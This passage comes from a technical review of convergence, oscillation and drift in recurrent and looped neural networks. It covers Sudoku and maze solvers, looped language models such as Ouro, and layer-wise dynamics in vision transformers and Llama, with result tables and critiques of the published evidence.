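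Shi and colleagues trained EqR on six tasks, including four other kinds of grid puzzle. The table gives the percentage solved when EqR chose among its candidate answers, and the percentage solved when a program checked the candidates against the rules and picked a correct one if there was any.

| Task | TRM | EqR, own choice | EqR, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme | 86.0 | 98.8 | 98.8 |
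| Maze-Hard | 91.6 | 87.4 | 95.0 |
| Light-Up | 99.7 | 80.2 | 91.4 |
| Nurikabe | 83.8 | 57.7 | 77.1 |
| Tapa | 72.8 | 17.4 | 26.7 |
| Heyawake | 86.4 | 18.8 | 31.6 |

On Sudoku, the checker doesn't improve the score, so EqR nearly always selects a correct answer when its runs have found one. On Nurikabe, it loses 19 points by failing to select correct answers that its runs had found. Scores on Tapa and Heyawake are low mainly because the runs seldom found a correct answer. Shi and colleagues were testing EqR as a rival method and may have tuned it less carefully than its inventors would, but the contrast with Sudoku is too large to ignore.

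Solving explicitly for a fixed point doesn't remove the problem of false fixed points. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad report 91.4% on Sudoku-Extreme and 93.1% on Maze-Hard for an Attractor Model with 27 million parameters. When Shi and colleagues trained Attractor Models on Maze-Hard, the models solved 80.7% of the mazes with a checker but only 53.6% without one.

A low residual isn't necessary for a correct answer either, since some runs on the other puzzles gave valid solutions while the state was still cycling or drifting.

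The halting score is a more natural signal, because it is trained to predict whether the current answer is correct. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports that Dillon solved 97% of Sudoku-Extreme by running several models and taking the answer of whichever halted first. In the 6,400-step runs of ordinary TRMs, choosing the answer with the highest halting score gave 98.1% accuracy on Sudoku, against 98.2% for the checker's choice. On Maze-Hard the figures were 85.1% and 91.6%, and the long runs did worse than the standard 16 steps, probably because they produced more wrong answers that could score higher than the correct one.

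Shi and colleagues' own method changes the map instead of the state by adding a guessed digit to the puzzle as if it had been supplied, then starting again. For the puzzles with false fixed points, a correct guess led to the solution in 73.9% of fresh starts. Continuing from the stuck state with the same guess never reached the solution, and the state usually remained at the wrong answer. The full method, which tries many guesses and restates the puzzle in equivalent forms, solved 99.7% of Sudoku-Extreme without a checker.

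## Recurrent reasoning models that oscillate or drift

In many runs of recurrent reasoning models, the state never settles. On most of the Sudokus that one TRM failed to solve, its state was still changing when the run ended, and Huginn's state circles or drifts for a few tokens. This motion could be part of the computation, or it could be a by-product that only delays when the model can stop. Researchers have tested this by removing the motion from trained models and by training models to settle.

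### How eigenvalues produce each kind of motion

A small deviation from the fixed point along an eigenvector of the Jacobian with a real eigenvalue λ is multiplied by λ at each update. It shrinks smoothly if λ is between 0 and 1, and it switches sides at every update if λ is negative. A pair of complex eigenvalues re^(±iω) acts on a plane. In suitable coordinates, each update rotates the deviation by the angle ω and multiplies its length by r, so the state follows a spiral.

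The table tracks a deviation that starts at 1. The spiral turns 45 degrees per update, and the table gives one of its two coordinates.

| Eigenvalue | 1 update | 2 | 3 | 4 | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 | Smooth decay |
| −0.9 | −0.90 | 0.81 | −0.73 | 0.66 | Alternation |
| Pair with r = 0.9, ω = 45° | 0.64 | 0.00 | −0.52 | −0.66 | Spiral |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | Never settles |

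The settling time depends only on the absolute value r. A deviation shrinks to a fraction δ of its original size after

log(1/δ) / (−log r)

updates. For δ = 0.01, this is about 7 updates at r = 0.5, 44 at r = 0.9 and 458 at r = 0.99. At r = 1 the formula gives no finite time. Some nonlinear maps, such as x − x³ from the first section, still converge in that case, but Labovich points out that they do so more slowly than exponentially. Under x − x³, going from 0.1 to 0.001 takes about half a million updates.

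Drift, as in the map h → h + v from the first section, requires an eigenvalue close to 1 and a push in the same direction at every update.

### A model that stops when its state settles

Oscillation matters most for models that stop once their state converges. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* introduces one, the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model (FPRM), which has 7 million parameters. It applies the same two transformer layers repeatedly, feeding the puzzle back in at every pass. Unlike HRM, it has no separate fast and slow modules. It halts when every number in its state changes by less than 10% of the state's largest number. The best reported version solved 94.2% of Sudoku-Extreme, but three training runs with a halting setting that used less compute averaged 80.6%.

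This rule is strict about alternation and lenient about slow, smooth decay. Along a single eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the distance to the fixed point is the step length divided by |1 − λ|, so the state is about half a step away if λ is −0.98 but 50 steps away if λ is 0.98.

To suppress oscillation, FPRM can take partial steps, a method called damping:

z → (1 − η)z + ηf(z), with η between 0 and 1.

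Damping with step size η leaves the fixed points unchanged but changes each eigenvalue λ to 1 + η(λ − 1). With η = 0.5, −1.1 becomes −0.05, so a fixed point that repelled nearby states now attracts them. An eigenvalue of 1.1 becomes 1.05 and still repels, while 0.9 becomes 0.95, so disturbances decay more slowly. The researchers prove that a small enough η makes a fixed point attracting if all its eigenvalues have real parts below 1. A damped model can therefore settle at a point that is not an attractor of the original map.

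### Removing the slow oscillation near a solution

In *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, Park and Rusch (2026) measured how much a slow oscillation delays settling in FPRM and HRM. They started from the fact that a slow component can delay the rest of the state. Suppose one component follows u → −0.9u and drives another through e → 0.5e + u. Without u, e would shrink to about a thousandth of its size in ten updates. But if u starts at 1 and e at 0, e is still about −0.25 after ten updates, because it now decays at the rate of u.

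For each puzzle, they used a numerical solver to find a fixed point that decodes to the correct solution, then computed the Jacobian there. They kept the cases in which the slowest component oscillated. In FPRM, this component alternated almost perfectly, with a median rotation of 179.7 degrees per update. In HRM, it spiraled slowly, with a median rotation of 3.9 degrees per update, or about 92 updates per full turn.

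Damping helps only with the first kind of motion. If a spiral turns 4 degrees per update with r = 0.98, taking half steps raises r to about 0.989, which nearly doubles the settling time.

Park and Rusch then intervened on the running models:

1. They let the model run until its state was close enough to the fixed point for the linear approximation to hold.
2. They split the deviation into the slow oscillating component and everything else.
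3. They multiplied the oscillating component by 1, one half or 0 and left the rest unchanged.
4. They let the original network continue and recorded how long the rest of the state took to settle.

The Jacobian predicts the effect of halving or removing the slowest component. Halving it halves the disturbance it causes elsewhere but doesn't change the factor r by which it shrinks at each update, so this saves only log 2/(−log r) updates, or about 7 at r = 0.9. Removing it lets the state settle at the rate of the next slowest component. In both models, the measured disturbances and the time saved closely matched these predictions. FPRM's decoded answer did not change.

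This is good evidence that the linear approximation works near these solutions. It is less informative about oscillation, because the researchers always selected the slowest component, and a slow component that decays smoothly would cause a similar delay. The size of the delay is more informative. Without the component's effect, the median settling time fell from 218 to 162 layer applications in FPRM and from 768 to 672 in HRM, so the oscillation accounts for about a quarter of the settling time in FPRM and an eighth in HRM.

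### Suppressing oscillation too early

The same motion may be useful earlier in a run. Park and Rusch estimated the direction of FPRM's alternation from its recent updates and halved every later step along that direction. Halving the steps changes an eigenvalue of −0.98 to 0.01, which removes the alternation almost completely.

When researchers began removing movement along an oscillating direction before the decoded answer had stabilised, final accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points and the answer took longer to stabilise. Accuracy didn't change when they began afterwards. As a control, they removed a similar amount of movement along a direction that didn't oscillate, and accuracy fell by 1.1 points, which could be chance.

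This suggests that alternation helps the model find the answer, but the estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the early intervention is a loss of 0.6 to 13.1 points, which overlaps the interval for the control.

The damping tests in *Fixed-Point Reasoners* support the same conclusion. Models trained and tested without damping solved 87.2% of a Sudoku sample on average, and adding damping only at test time lowered this to 83.8%. Models trained and tested with damping solved 90.3%. Each average covers just three training runs, so the differences are uncertain.

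Damping may do no harm in FPRM because it starts late. The model reduces η only after the residual has stopped improving for a set number of updates, and by then many answers have probably stabilised.

### Convergence up to a rotation

Since removing oscillations can damage the computation, Park and Rusch designed a network in which one kind of motion cannot affect the answer. They call it the Quotient Recurrent Reasoner (QRR). It groups the numbers in each token's vector into pairs and treats each pair as a point in a plane. Turning all the pairs of one token through the same angle leaves the prediction unchanged. It also has no effect on later updates, except that their results are turned by the same angle. If g stands for such a set of rotations, one per token, the update satisfies

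f(g·z) = g·f(z).

States that differ only by these rotations count as the same state. The model has converged when another update would do nothing except rotate the tokens, so the test for convergence is the smallest value of

‖f(z) − g·z‖ / ‖z‖

over all choices of g.

For example, suppose the state is a point in a plane, and each update turns it by 30 degrees about the origin and halves the difference between its distance from the origin and 1. The point approaches the circle of radius 1 and keeps moving around it. Its ordinary residual settles at about 0.52, but the residual after allowing for rotation falls to zero. The attractor is a circle in the original coordinates, and it becomes a fixed point only when all points on the circle count as one state.

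Ignoring the angle is safe because nothing else in the network depends on it. The same reasoning would not apply to FPRM's alternation, which drives the rest of the state. QRR can also have other oscillations, which still count as movement.

The table compares how the two models halt on Sudoku-Extreme and on mazes with a single shortest path.

| Task | Model | Runs that halted (%) | Median updates to halt | Correct when halted (%) |
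|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | FPRM | 100.0 | 122 | 91.1 |
| Sudoku | QRR | 98.0 | 27 | 99.9 |
| Mazes | FPRM | 96.4 | 36 | 98.2 |
| Mazes | QRR | 98.0 | 42 | 98.5 |

On Sudoku, nearly all of QRR's errors come from runs that never halt, so a settled state is almost always correct. FPRM halts on every puzzle, including the 8.9% it gets wrong. On the mazes, QRR has no advantage in speed and little in accuracy.

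QRR solved 97.9% of the Sudokus overall, compared with 91.5% for FPRM. The symmetry alone doesn't explain this lead, because QRR also uses momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, and its accuracy fell to 87.8% without it. The version without momentum still halted after a median of 28 updates, and it halted on a wrong answer in only 0.1% of cases, so the reliable halting seems to come from the symmetry. A version that allowed only one shared angle for all tokens never halted, which suggests that different tokens rotate at different speeds.

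### The same task with different dynamics

FPRM alternates while HRM spirals, but these models also differ in design. *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers* (Kim, 2026) shows that networks with the same design can differ in much the same way. Kim trained 15 tiny looped transformers, each with a state of 16 numbers, to decide whether a quantity h, the evidence, was positive or negative. In some trials the evidence disappeared partway through, so the network had to hold its decision. The networks differed in their initial weights and in how often the evidence disappeared. All reached 100% accuracy.

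A network of this kind can have two attractors, one for each decision. Kim gradually strengthened the evidence for one decision and tracked the attractor for the other. The networks lost that second attractor in two main ways.

#### The attractor disappears

In a fold, an attractor and an unstable fixed point merge and disappear. For example, when ε is −0.0001, the map u → u + ε + u² has an attractor at −0.01, where the slope is 0.98, and an unstable fixed point at 0.01. The two points merge when ε reaches zero. When ε is slightly positive, there is no fixed point, but the steps near zero are still tiny, so the state takes a long time to leave. At ε = 0.0001, leaving takes about 157 updates.

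Kim used this map to predict how long the trained networks would take. In theory, the time to leave multiplied by the gap between the slope and 1, measured at the same distance on the other side of the fold, should approach π. In the example, 157 × 0.02 is 3.14. The product averaged 3.146 across seven trained networks.

The theory also predicts that if the strength of the evidence is spread evenly around the fold, the share of problems that need more than N updates falls as 1/N². Doubling the number of updates therefore cuts the share of unfinished problems to a quarter.

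#### The attractor becomes unstable

In a Neimark–Sacker transition, the fixed point stays where it is, but a pair of complex eigenvalues reaches an absolute value of 1. Small deviations that used to spiral inwards now spiral outwards, and the state circles within a limited region. In the network Kim followed in detail, this happened at h = 0.0386, with one turn about every 42 updates. The state moved to the other decision only when h reached about 0.05. Kim found no comparable formula for how long this takes.

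#### Why the Jacobian at rest doesn't distinguish them

Both transitions can begin from the same eigenvalues, so the Jacobian's eigenvalues measured without evidence (h = 0) don't always show which transition will occur. Suppose two networks each have the eigenvalues 0.9 ± 0.1i at h = 0. In the first, the eigenvalues change as 0.9 ± √(h − 0.01). They meet at 0.9 when h = 0.01 and are real from then on, and one of them reaches 1 at h = 0.02, as in a fold. In the second, they change as 0.9 + 5h ± 0.1i. They stay complex, and their absolute value reaches 1 at about h = 0.019, as in a Neimark–Sacker transition.

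The trained networks were consistent with this. A measure of how strongly the Jacobian rotates the state ranged from 0.067 to 0.140 in the fold networks and from 0.098 to 0.190 in the others, so the two groups overlapped. The Jacobian at rest was still somewhat informative, because among the networks with two attractors, all those whose leading eigenvalue was real at rest went on to have a fold.

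The initial weights mattered much more than how often the evidence disappeared. Of ten networks given the same task but different initial weights, five went through a fold, one went through a Neimark–Sacker transition, one kept both attractors throughout the tested range, and three had only one attractor. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* instead attributes the type of convergence to training pressure. The two findings are compatible, because Kim changed only one aspect of the training task.

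It is unclear how far these results apply to large models, which have far more eigenvalues and many interacting tokens. In small untrained models, the state often stays bounded but never settles. In *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers*, the state was still moving after 20,000 passes in one or two of every ten random initialisations, although a limit on the linear part of the update kept it from growing.

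### Training a looped model to settle

A model can also settle into a state that gives the wrong answer on tasks other than Sudoku. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* describes a small model that learned to copy a symbol in eight passes. Training made its fixed point more stable, lowering the spectral radius from about 0.84 to 0.72. But the model answered correctly only within a few passes of the eighth, and its answer was no longer correct by the time it reached the fixed point.

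*Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes STARS, a training method aimed at both stability and accuracy. STARS varies the number of passes at random and adds a penalty meant to reduce the Jacobian's spectral radius at the state the model has reached. A simpler penalty on the difference between successive states had almost no effect.

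They first trained a one-layer looped transformer to add four-digit numbers. With STARS, its state settled and its accuracy stayed at 100% however many passes it made. Raising the penalty weight from 0.1 to 0.15 or 0.2 made the task hard for the model to learn. This is probably because the model has no input injection, so a contraction would bring every sum of the same length to the same state.

The penalty is also a poor measure of the spectral radius. The published algorithm multiplies a random vector v of length 1 by the Jacobian J and penalises the squared length of the result. With a single multiplication, the expected penalty is the squared stretch averaged over all directions. For the matrix in the first section with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5), this average is about 50, although the spectral radius is 0.5. In a model with thousands of dimensions, one slow direction would barely change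 the penalty. The method therefore has to be judged by its results.

Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned the 1.4-billion-parameter version of Ouro, whose state drifts when the model runs for longer than it did in training. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | 2 passes | 4 passes | 8 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro | 64.5 | 67.4 | 55.1 |
| Ouro with ordinary fine-tuning | 65.3 | 70.5 | 53.0 |
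| Ouro with STARS | 66.9 | 74.2 | 65.6 |

STARS improved accuracy over ordinary fine-tuning by 3.7 points at four passes and 12.6 at eight, but took about twice as much compute to train. Accuracy still fell by 8.6 points between four and eight passes, so the model had not settled on its best answers by the fourth pass. The paper plots the state's path for the addition model but reports only accuracy for Ouro, so it is unclear whether STARS gave Ouro an attractor or just made its drift less harmful.

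Some of the gain may come from the number of passes used in training. STARS trained Ouro with between 1 and 16 passes, so eight passes no longer fell outside the training range. In separate tests, randomizing the number of training passes and adding the penalty each slowed the loss of accuracy, and combining them generally slowed it most.

Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement rather than normalisation keeps depth reusable in looped language models*, give further reason to think familiarity matters. Ouro normally rescales its state after every pass. When they removed this rescaling from all but the last pass, accuracy on a task with two possible answers fell to zero by the fourth pass, because the model had stopped giving either answer. The state had not grown out of control, since its length stayed within about twice its value after one pass.

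They then trained small models from scratch with and without the rescaling, using 16 random seeds for each. The models trained without it did at least as well, and better when run beyond their training depth. Rescaling was therefore not essential in itself, and Ouro probably broke because it was run with a different loop from the one it had learned. This would also explain why damping seemed to help FPRM only when the model had trained with it.

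## Directional convergence in vision transformers

An ordinary vision transformer has different weights in every layer, so it has no repeated map that could have a fixed point. *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs* (Jacobs, Fel and colleagues, 2025) argues that the layers nevertheless behave like a few blocks, each applied repeatedly, and that the direction of each token's vector converges in the last layers. The evidence is better for the first claim than for the second.

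A vision transformer splits an image into patches and keeps a vector for each one. It also has a class token, which gathers information about the whole image. Some models add register tokens, which don't correspond to any patch and serve as extra working space. The main experiments use DINOv2, a family of vision transformers that Meta trained on unlabeled images.

### Finding blocks of similar layers

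Jacobs and colleagues compared two layers by taking the cosine similarity between the same token's vectors at each layer. In every model they examined, the layers formed a few groups of consecutive layers, with high similarity within groups and lower similarity between them.

The algorithm divides the stack of layers into k consecutive segments, choosing the division with the highest total score. A segment's score is the average similarity over all pairs of its layers, including each layer paired with itself. For example, suppose that a stack has four layers and k = 2. Layers 1 and 2 have a similarity of 0.9, as do layers 3 and 4, and all other pairs of different layers have 0.5. Cutting in the middle gives two segments that score 0.95 each, or 1.90 in total, while cutting after layer 1 gives 1 + 0.76 = 1.76. A single layer always scores 1, the maximum, so the algorithm also sets a minimum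 segment length.

For the 12 layers of DINOv2-Base, the best division into three gives layers 1–7, 8–10 and 11–12.

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so neighbouring states tend to be similar even when the layers do different work. To test whether layers do similar work, Jacobs and colleagues replaced layers of DINOv2-Base with copies of other layers. Accuracy held up when the copy came from the same block and collapsed when it came from a different one. This is direct evidence about the original network, but layers in the same block also tend to be closer together, which could partly explain the result. Comparing swaps over equal distances would show whether the block boundaries themselves matter.

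Another vision transformer of the same size, fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, provides weaker support. Substitutes built on the algorithm's divisions were often more accurate than those built on random divisions by over one standard deviation. If the random results follow a normal distribution, about one random division in six would do that well.

### Training a substitute with shared weights

The substitute, called Raptor, has one set of weights per block and applies each block as many times as the original has layers in that segment. It therefore does about as much computation as the original. Jacobs and colleagues trained it to reproduce the original's state after every layer, in two stages:

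1. Each block learns its own segment separately. At first, half of the training signal comes from predicting the next layer's state from the original's true state, a method called teacher forcing. The other half comes from continuing from the block's own previous output. The share of teacher forcing falls to zero over the first five of 20 passes through the data.
2. The researchers then connect the blocks and train all 12 steps together, with each step starting from the substitute's own output.

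Training the substitute on its own outputs is essential because small errors build up. With teacher forcing alone, a three-block substitute classified only 3.9% of ImageNet images correctly. Training on its own outputs raised accuracy to 72.7%, and the full procedure reached 83.0%.

The table compares the finished substitutes with two DINOv2 models. Each model's weights are frozen, and only a simple output layer is trained for each task. The segmentation score measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, and the depth error is in metres.

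| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Segmentation score (%) | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raptor, 2 blocks | 81.2 | 39.6 | 0.648 |
| Raptor, 3 blocks | 83.0 | 43.0 | 0.618 |
| Raptor, 4 blocks | 83.2 | 43.6 | 0.607 |
| DINOv2-Small | 80.9 | 44.6 | 0.600 |
| DINOv2-Base (the original) | 84.5 | 47.5 | 0.578 |

The substitute with two blocks keeps 96% of the original's ImageNet accuracy, and the one with three keeps 98%. DINOv2-Small, a narrower model that shares no weights between layers, also reaches 96%, which makes these percentages less impressive. On segmentation and depth, which need detail about individual patches, all three substitutes do worse than DINOv2-Small.

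Matching the original's intermediate states is a harder test than matching its accuracy. The cosine similarity between the substitutes' states and the original's was mostly above 0.7. That is far above chance for vectors with hundreds of dimensions, but 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so the states match only roughly.

The substitute is also not quite a repeated map because, as Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge, its update depends on the step as well as the state. Each block receives the number of the layer it is imitating and uses it to rescale its attention output, its feed-forward output and its final state. Adding this signal raised accuracy by 2.5 points at an early stage of development.

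In *One Block, Multiple Depths*, Bulat, Ouali and Tzimiropoulos (2026) trained a single block to reproduce DINOv2-Base's final output when the same block is applied 12 times. Without step information or intermediate states to match, it came fairly close, reaching 79.4% on ImageNet. Imitating the output therefore doesn't require the blocks that Jacobs and colleagues found.

Distinct stages of processing don't require distinct blocks either. In *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition*, Byra, Olszowiec and colleagues (2026) trained a network from scratch that applies one block 12 times. It reached 77.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 78.9% for an ordinary network of the same width and depth, but the gap grew to 10 points at half that width. The network's attention picked out the main object best around the middle of the 12 steps, while classification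 continued to improve until the end. The weights were the same at every step, so these differences came from the states the block received.

### Whether training creates the blocks

A network can be easy to imitate without having learned a repeated procedure. Jacobs and colleagues found that their substitutes reproduced the states of untrained vision transformers better than those of trained ones. Skip connections, which carry each layer's input forward unchanged, do not fully explain this result, because removing them from an untrained network made the fit only slightly worse.

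Training methods still make a difference. Stochastic depth skips layers at random during training, which probably encourages each layer to work with the output of several earlier ones. With higher skip rates, the layers became more similar and a substitute fitted them better, at least until the rates were high enough to make training unreliable. The fit also got worse once a network began to overfit its training images. Some of the structure therefore comes from the architecture and some from training, and a good fit alone doesn't distinguish the two sources.

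### How directions approach the final layer

Jacobs and colleagues studied the states themselves mainly in DINOv2-Giant, a 40-layer model larger than the one their substitutes imitate. The state vectors grew longer with depth, which they say rules out convergence in the ordinary sense. They therefore divided each vector by its length and measured the cosine similarity between its directions at layer ℓ and at the last layer, L. The similarity followed an S-shaped curve that levelled off near 1, which they interpret as a "directional fixed point".

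The curve has to end at 1, because at the last layer it compares a vector with itself. Levelling off just before that is also weak evidence of convergence, because cosine similarity hardly changes at small angles. If a direction turns by a constant 2.25 degrees per layer, it is still 22.5 degrees from its final direction ten layers before the end, but the similarity is already 0.92. Four layers before the end, it is 0.99. A direction that turns steadily through 180 degrees produces a full S-shaped curve from −1 to 1.

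How early the curve rises is more informative, but growth in length can also raise it. Write the final state as x_L = x_ℓ + u, where u is everything that the later layers add. If u is perpendicular to x_ℓ, as unrelated vectors nearly are in a space with many dimensions, then

cos(x_ℓ, x_L) = ‖x_ℓ‖ / ‖x_L‖.

A state that is already 90% as long as the final one would therefore have a similarity of 0.9 even if the remaining layers added random vectors. Only a similarity above the ratio of the two lengths shows that later layers reinforce the state's existing direction. Another useful control would be treating layer 30 as the last layer. If the curve again levelled off just before that layer, its shape would be weak evidence of where the network settles.

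The angle between a token's directions in consecutive layers avoids the problem because it doesn't refer to the final layer. By this measure, register tokens turned slowly, patch tokens turned faster, and the class token turned most sharply in the last layers. Register tokens also approached their final directions first. The slow turning of the registers is compatible with settling, but the sharp late turn of the class token is not, because a state turns less as it approaches a fixed point.

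Jacobs and colleagues also averaged the paths of images from each of five ImageNet classes and plotted the averages in two dimensions. Each class's average path curled into its own compact region, which they call an angular attractor. But a simple classifier can identify most ImageNet classes from DINOv2's final state, so images of different classes must end in different regions whether or not those regions are attractors. Averaging also hides how widely the individual images are spread.

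### Why the length can keep growing

A state's direction can converge while the state itself moves away from every fixed point. For example, under the map (x, y) → (1.1x, 1.05y), a state that starts at 45 degrees to the x-axis is within 9 degrees of it after 40 updates, because y/x shrinks by about 5% with each update. Over the same 40 updates, the state's length grows more than 30-fold. The map's only fixed point is the origin, which repels in every direction because both eigenvalues are above 1.

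As the first section noted, a token's direction in a pre-norm transformer turns more slowly as the token grows longer, from that growth alone. *Normalization in Attention Dynamics* (Karagodin, Ge and colleagues, 2025) derives the rate of turning for a simplified network with attention but no feed-forward layers. The rate is the size of the update's component perpendicular to the token, divided by the token's length.

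They also show how this affects convergence when all layers have the same very simple weights. If the tokens start out perpendicular, their directions gradually merge. When the network resets every vector to a standard length after each update, the angle between them shrinks exponentially, as it would near an attractor with eigenvalues below 1. With pre-norm, the angle eventually shrinks only in proportion to 1/t, where t is the depth, so halving the angle requires doubling the depth.

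Direction is worth studying, even though it is only part of the state, because the final normalisation removes the state's length before the network produces its output.

### Whether disturbances shrink

The perturbation test doesn't depend on the shape of the similarity curve, so it could be better evidence. Jacobs and colleagues added a small random vector at one layer and tracked the direction of the disturbed state. On average, its path bent back towards the undisturbed path.

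Growth in the state's length can produce this result even if later layers don't correct the disturbance. A disturbance of length 2, perpendicular to a state of length 20, turns the state by 5.7 degrees. If later layers leave the disturbance unchanged while the state grows to length 100, the disturbance turns the state by only 1.1 degrees.

Introducing the disturbance at different layers helps to separate the two explanations. If the layers only carry the disturbance forward, the final angle depends on the size of the disturbance and the final length of the state, so it is the same wherever the disturbance enters. If the layers correct the disturbance, an early one should have less effect on the final angle than a late one.

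The class token shows this pattern, since late disturbances changed its final direction more than early ones. For patch tokens, the published descriptions conflict. In one, the effect is smaller when more layers remain after the disturbance, which would indicate that the layers correct it. In the other, the effect is smaller when the disturbance enters later, which would indicate that the layers amplify it. Reporting the absolute size of the disturbance after each layer would resolve the conflict.

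### Late updates along few directions

Jacobs and colleagues also measured the stable rank of the changes in direction that one layer makes to many tokens. This is the sum of the squared singular values of the matrix of changes, divided by the largest squared singular value. It is 1 if all the changes lie along one line and k if they are spread equally over k perpendicular directions. The stable rank fell with depth to about six in the last layers, and the patch tokens increasingly moved in the same direction.

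This shows that the late layers make coordinated changes, but not that the changes are shrinking toward zero. A layer that adds the same large vector to every token makes a rank-1 change to the states, no matter how many times it is repeated. Stable rank also gives little weight to small changes. A matrix of changes with one singular value of 10 and a hundred singular values of 1 has a stable rank of 2, although the changes span 101 directions.

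Finally, they fitted a single linear map to the average direction of each type of token, to approximately turn each layer's direction into the next layer's. Its eigenvalues were just below 1 in absolute value, which they interpreted as weak contraction. But they had scaled every state to length 1 before fitting, and they note that this explains why the eigenvalues stay within the unit circle. By the same test, the growing map (x, y) → (1.1x, 1.05y) would also appear to contract weakly. Once the state's direction is close to the x-axis, a linear map fitted to the scaled states has eigenvalues of about 1 and 0.95.

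### Running past the last layer

Unlike the original network, the substitute can be tested for a fixed point by running its last block again after layer 12. A substitute can imitate all 12 layers well without having a fixed point. For example, if every layer of a network added the same nonzero vector v, one repeated block could reproduce the network perfectly, but h → h + v has no fixed point. In the three-block and four-block substitutes, the last block runs only twice, which is too few times to show whether its output converges.

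Jacobs and colleagues do not report running the block beyond layer 12. The layer signal complicates such a run because the block would receive a number that was not used in training. If the signal were held at 12, the same map would be applied at every step, and researchers could measure its residual and its response to disturbances.

A related model's accuracy fell almost to chance when it ran for more steps than it was trained with. *Training Crossroads for Recurrent Vision Transformers* (Gruszczynski, Olszowiec and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-block network trained with 12 steps on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Its accuracy was 65.8% at 12 steps, 2.9% at 60 and 1.7% at 108, where chance is 1%. When the researchers used a numerical solver to look for a fixed point, the solver diverged.

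Training over longer runs made the network more robust to extra steps. Each run had 96 steps divided into eight stages, with a correct answer required at the end of each stage and no backpropagation between stages. The network trained this way had 63.5% accuracy at 96 steps and 61.3% at 192. As with looped language models, tolerance of extra steps seems to depend on how the network was trained.

Bulat and colleagues ran the closest thing to a test on an imitation of DINOv2. They trained two repeated blocks while randomly skipping 30% of their 12 steps. In both, the feed-forward weights were an adjustable mixture of several stored sets. In the better model, the mixture depended on the step's position between the first and last, and ImageNet accuracy rose from 82.6% with eight steps to 83.7% with 16. But the position signal always ends at the same value, so extra steps divide the same schedule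 more finely rather than extending it.

The other model set the mixture from the current features and had no step signal, so running it for 24 steps continued the same process. Its ImageNet accuracy and segmentation score hardly changed after step 12, while its depth error rose slightly, from 0.498 to 0.507. These results are compatible with a state that has nearly settled, but Bulat and colleagues measured only task performance, which can stay level while the state keeps changing.

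## Whether activations converge across the layers of ordinary language models

An ordinary language model has different weights in every layer, so it has no fixed point in the strict sense. Several researchers still describe its residual stream as moving towards attractors. Their claims build on an older idea from image recognition, that successive layers refine a single estimate.

### Refining an estimate without settling

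Residual networks (ResNets) are image classifiers in which each block of layers adds its output to its input, as transformer layers do. Removing almost any one block from a trained ResNet barely lowers its accuracy, which would be surprising if every block built a new representation from the one before. *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber, 2016) proposed that neighbouring blocks estimate the same features, with the first block giving a rough estimate and the later ones refining it.

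If a feature has the value a_k after block k and is approaching the value A, their hypothesis predicts that the error, a_k − A, averages zero over many images. They tested this on a 50-layer ResNet with 5,000 images. In the first three of the network's four stages, the average error was close to zero and the spread of the errors shrank from block to block.

A random walk can pass the same test. The target A is unknown, so the test must use a substitute, most naturally the stage's final output. Suppose each block only adds independent noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The difference from the final output then averages zero, and its standard deviation falls from 2 when four blocks remain to 1 when one remains, even though the blocks aren't refining anything.

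Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, defined refinement more precisely as each block moving the state in a direction that lowers the loss. They measured the angle between each block's output and the gradient of the loss, and found that the outputs tended to point against the gradient, especially in later blocks. But moving in a direction that lowers the loss doesn't imply converging to a fixed point. If the loss is e^(−x), a gradient step of size 1 gives x + e^(−x), the map from the first section that has no fixed point.

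They also applied the last block of a trained 110-layer ResNet 20 extra times. The activations exploded until the researchers scaled down the block's output. With scaling, the loss fell from 0.0012 to 0.0010 on training images but rose on test images. Accuracy on borderline test images rose from 43% to 53%, but there were only about 51 of these, so the gain was five images. The original block was improving its input but had no nearby fixed point.

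Most of the evidence for refinement in language models concerns their predictions. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* that the top predictions at early layers are mostly very common tokens, which later layers replace with tokens that fit the context. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) cites self-repair, in which later layers correct the errors of earlier ones, as further support for iterative refinement.

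A prediction can improve at every layer even if the layers do different jobs. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) summarises earlier work that found four phases: combining word pieces, building features, gathering evidence for candidate tokens and suppressing irrelevant features. This is closer to a sequence of different steps than to one repeated procedure. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) applies a chosen range of layers in an ordinary language model several times. It interpolates between states to stabilise the path, so it doesn't rely on the layers settling by themselves.

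### Growing steps and rising similarity in Llama

The best-known claim of attractor-like behaviour in an ordinary language model comes from *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025). They recorded the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of 1,000 Wikipedia passages, before the attention part and before the feed-forward part of each of the model's 32 layers. This gave 64 states for each passage, each with 4,096 numbers. They call each of the 4,096 positions a unit.

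A unit's values at successive readings were highly correlated across passages, above 0.8 even in the earliest layers and higher later on. The researchers found this continuity surprising, but some correlation is expected because the skip connection carries each unit's value forward and the layer only adds to it. Even if the added values were unrelated to the existing ones and had 56% as much variance, the correlation would still be 0.8.

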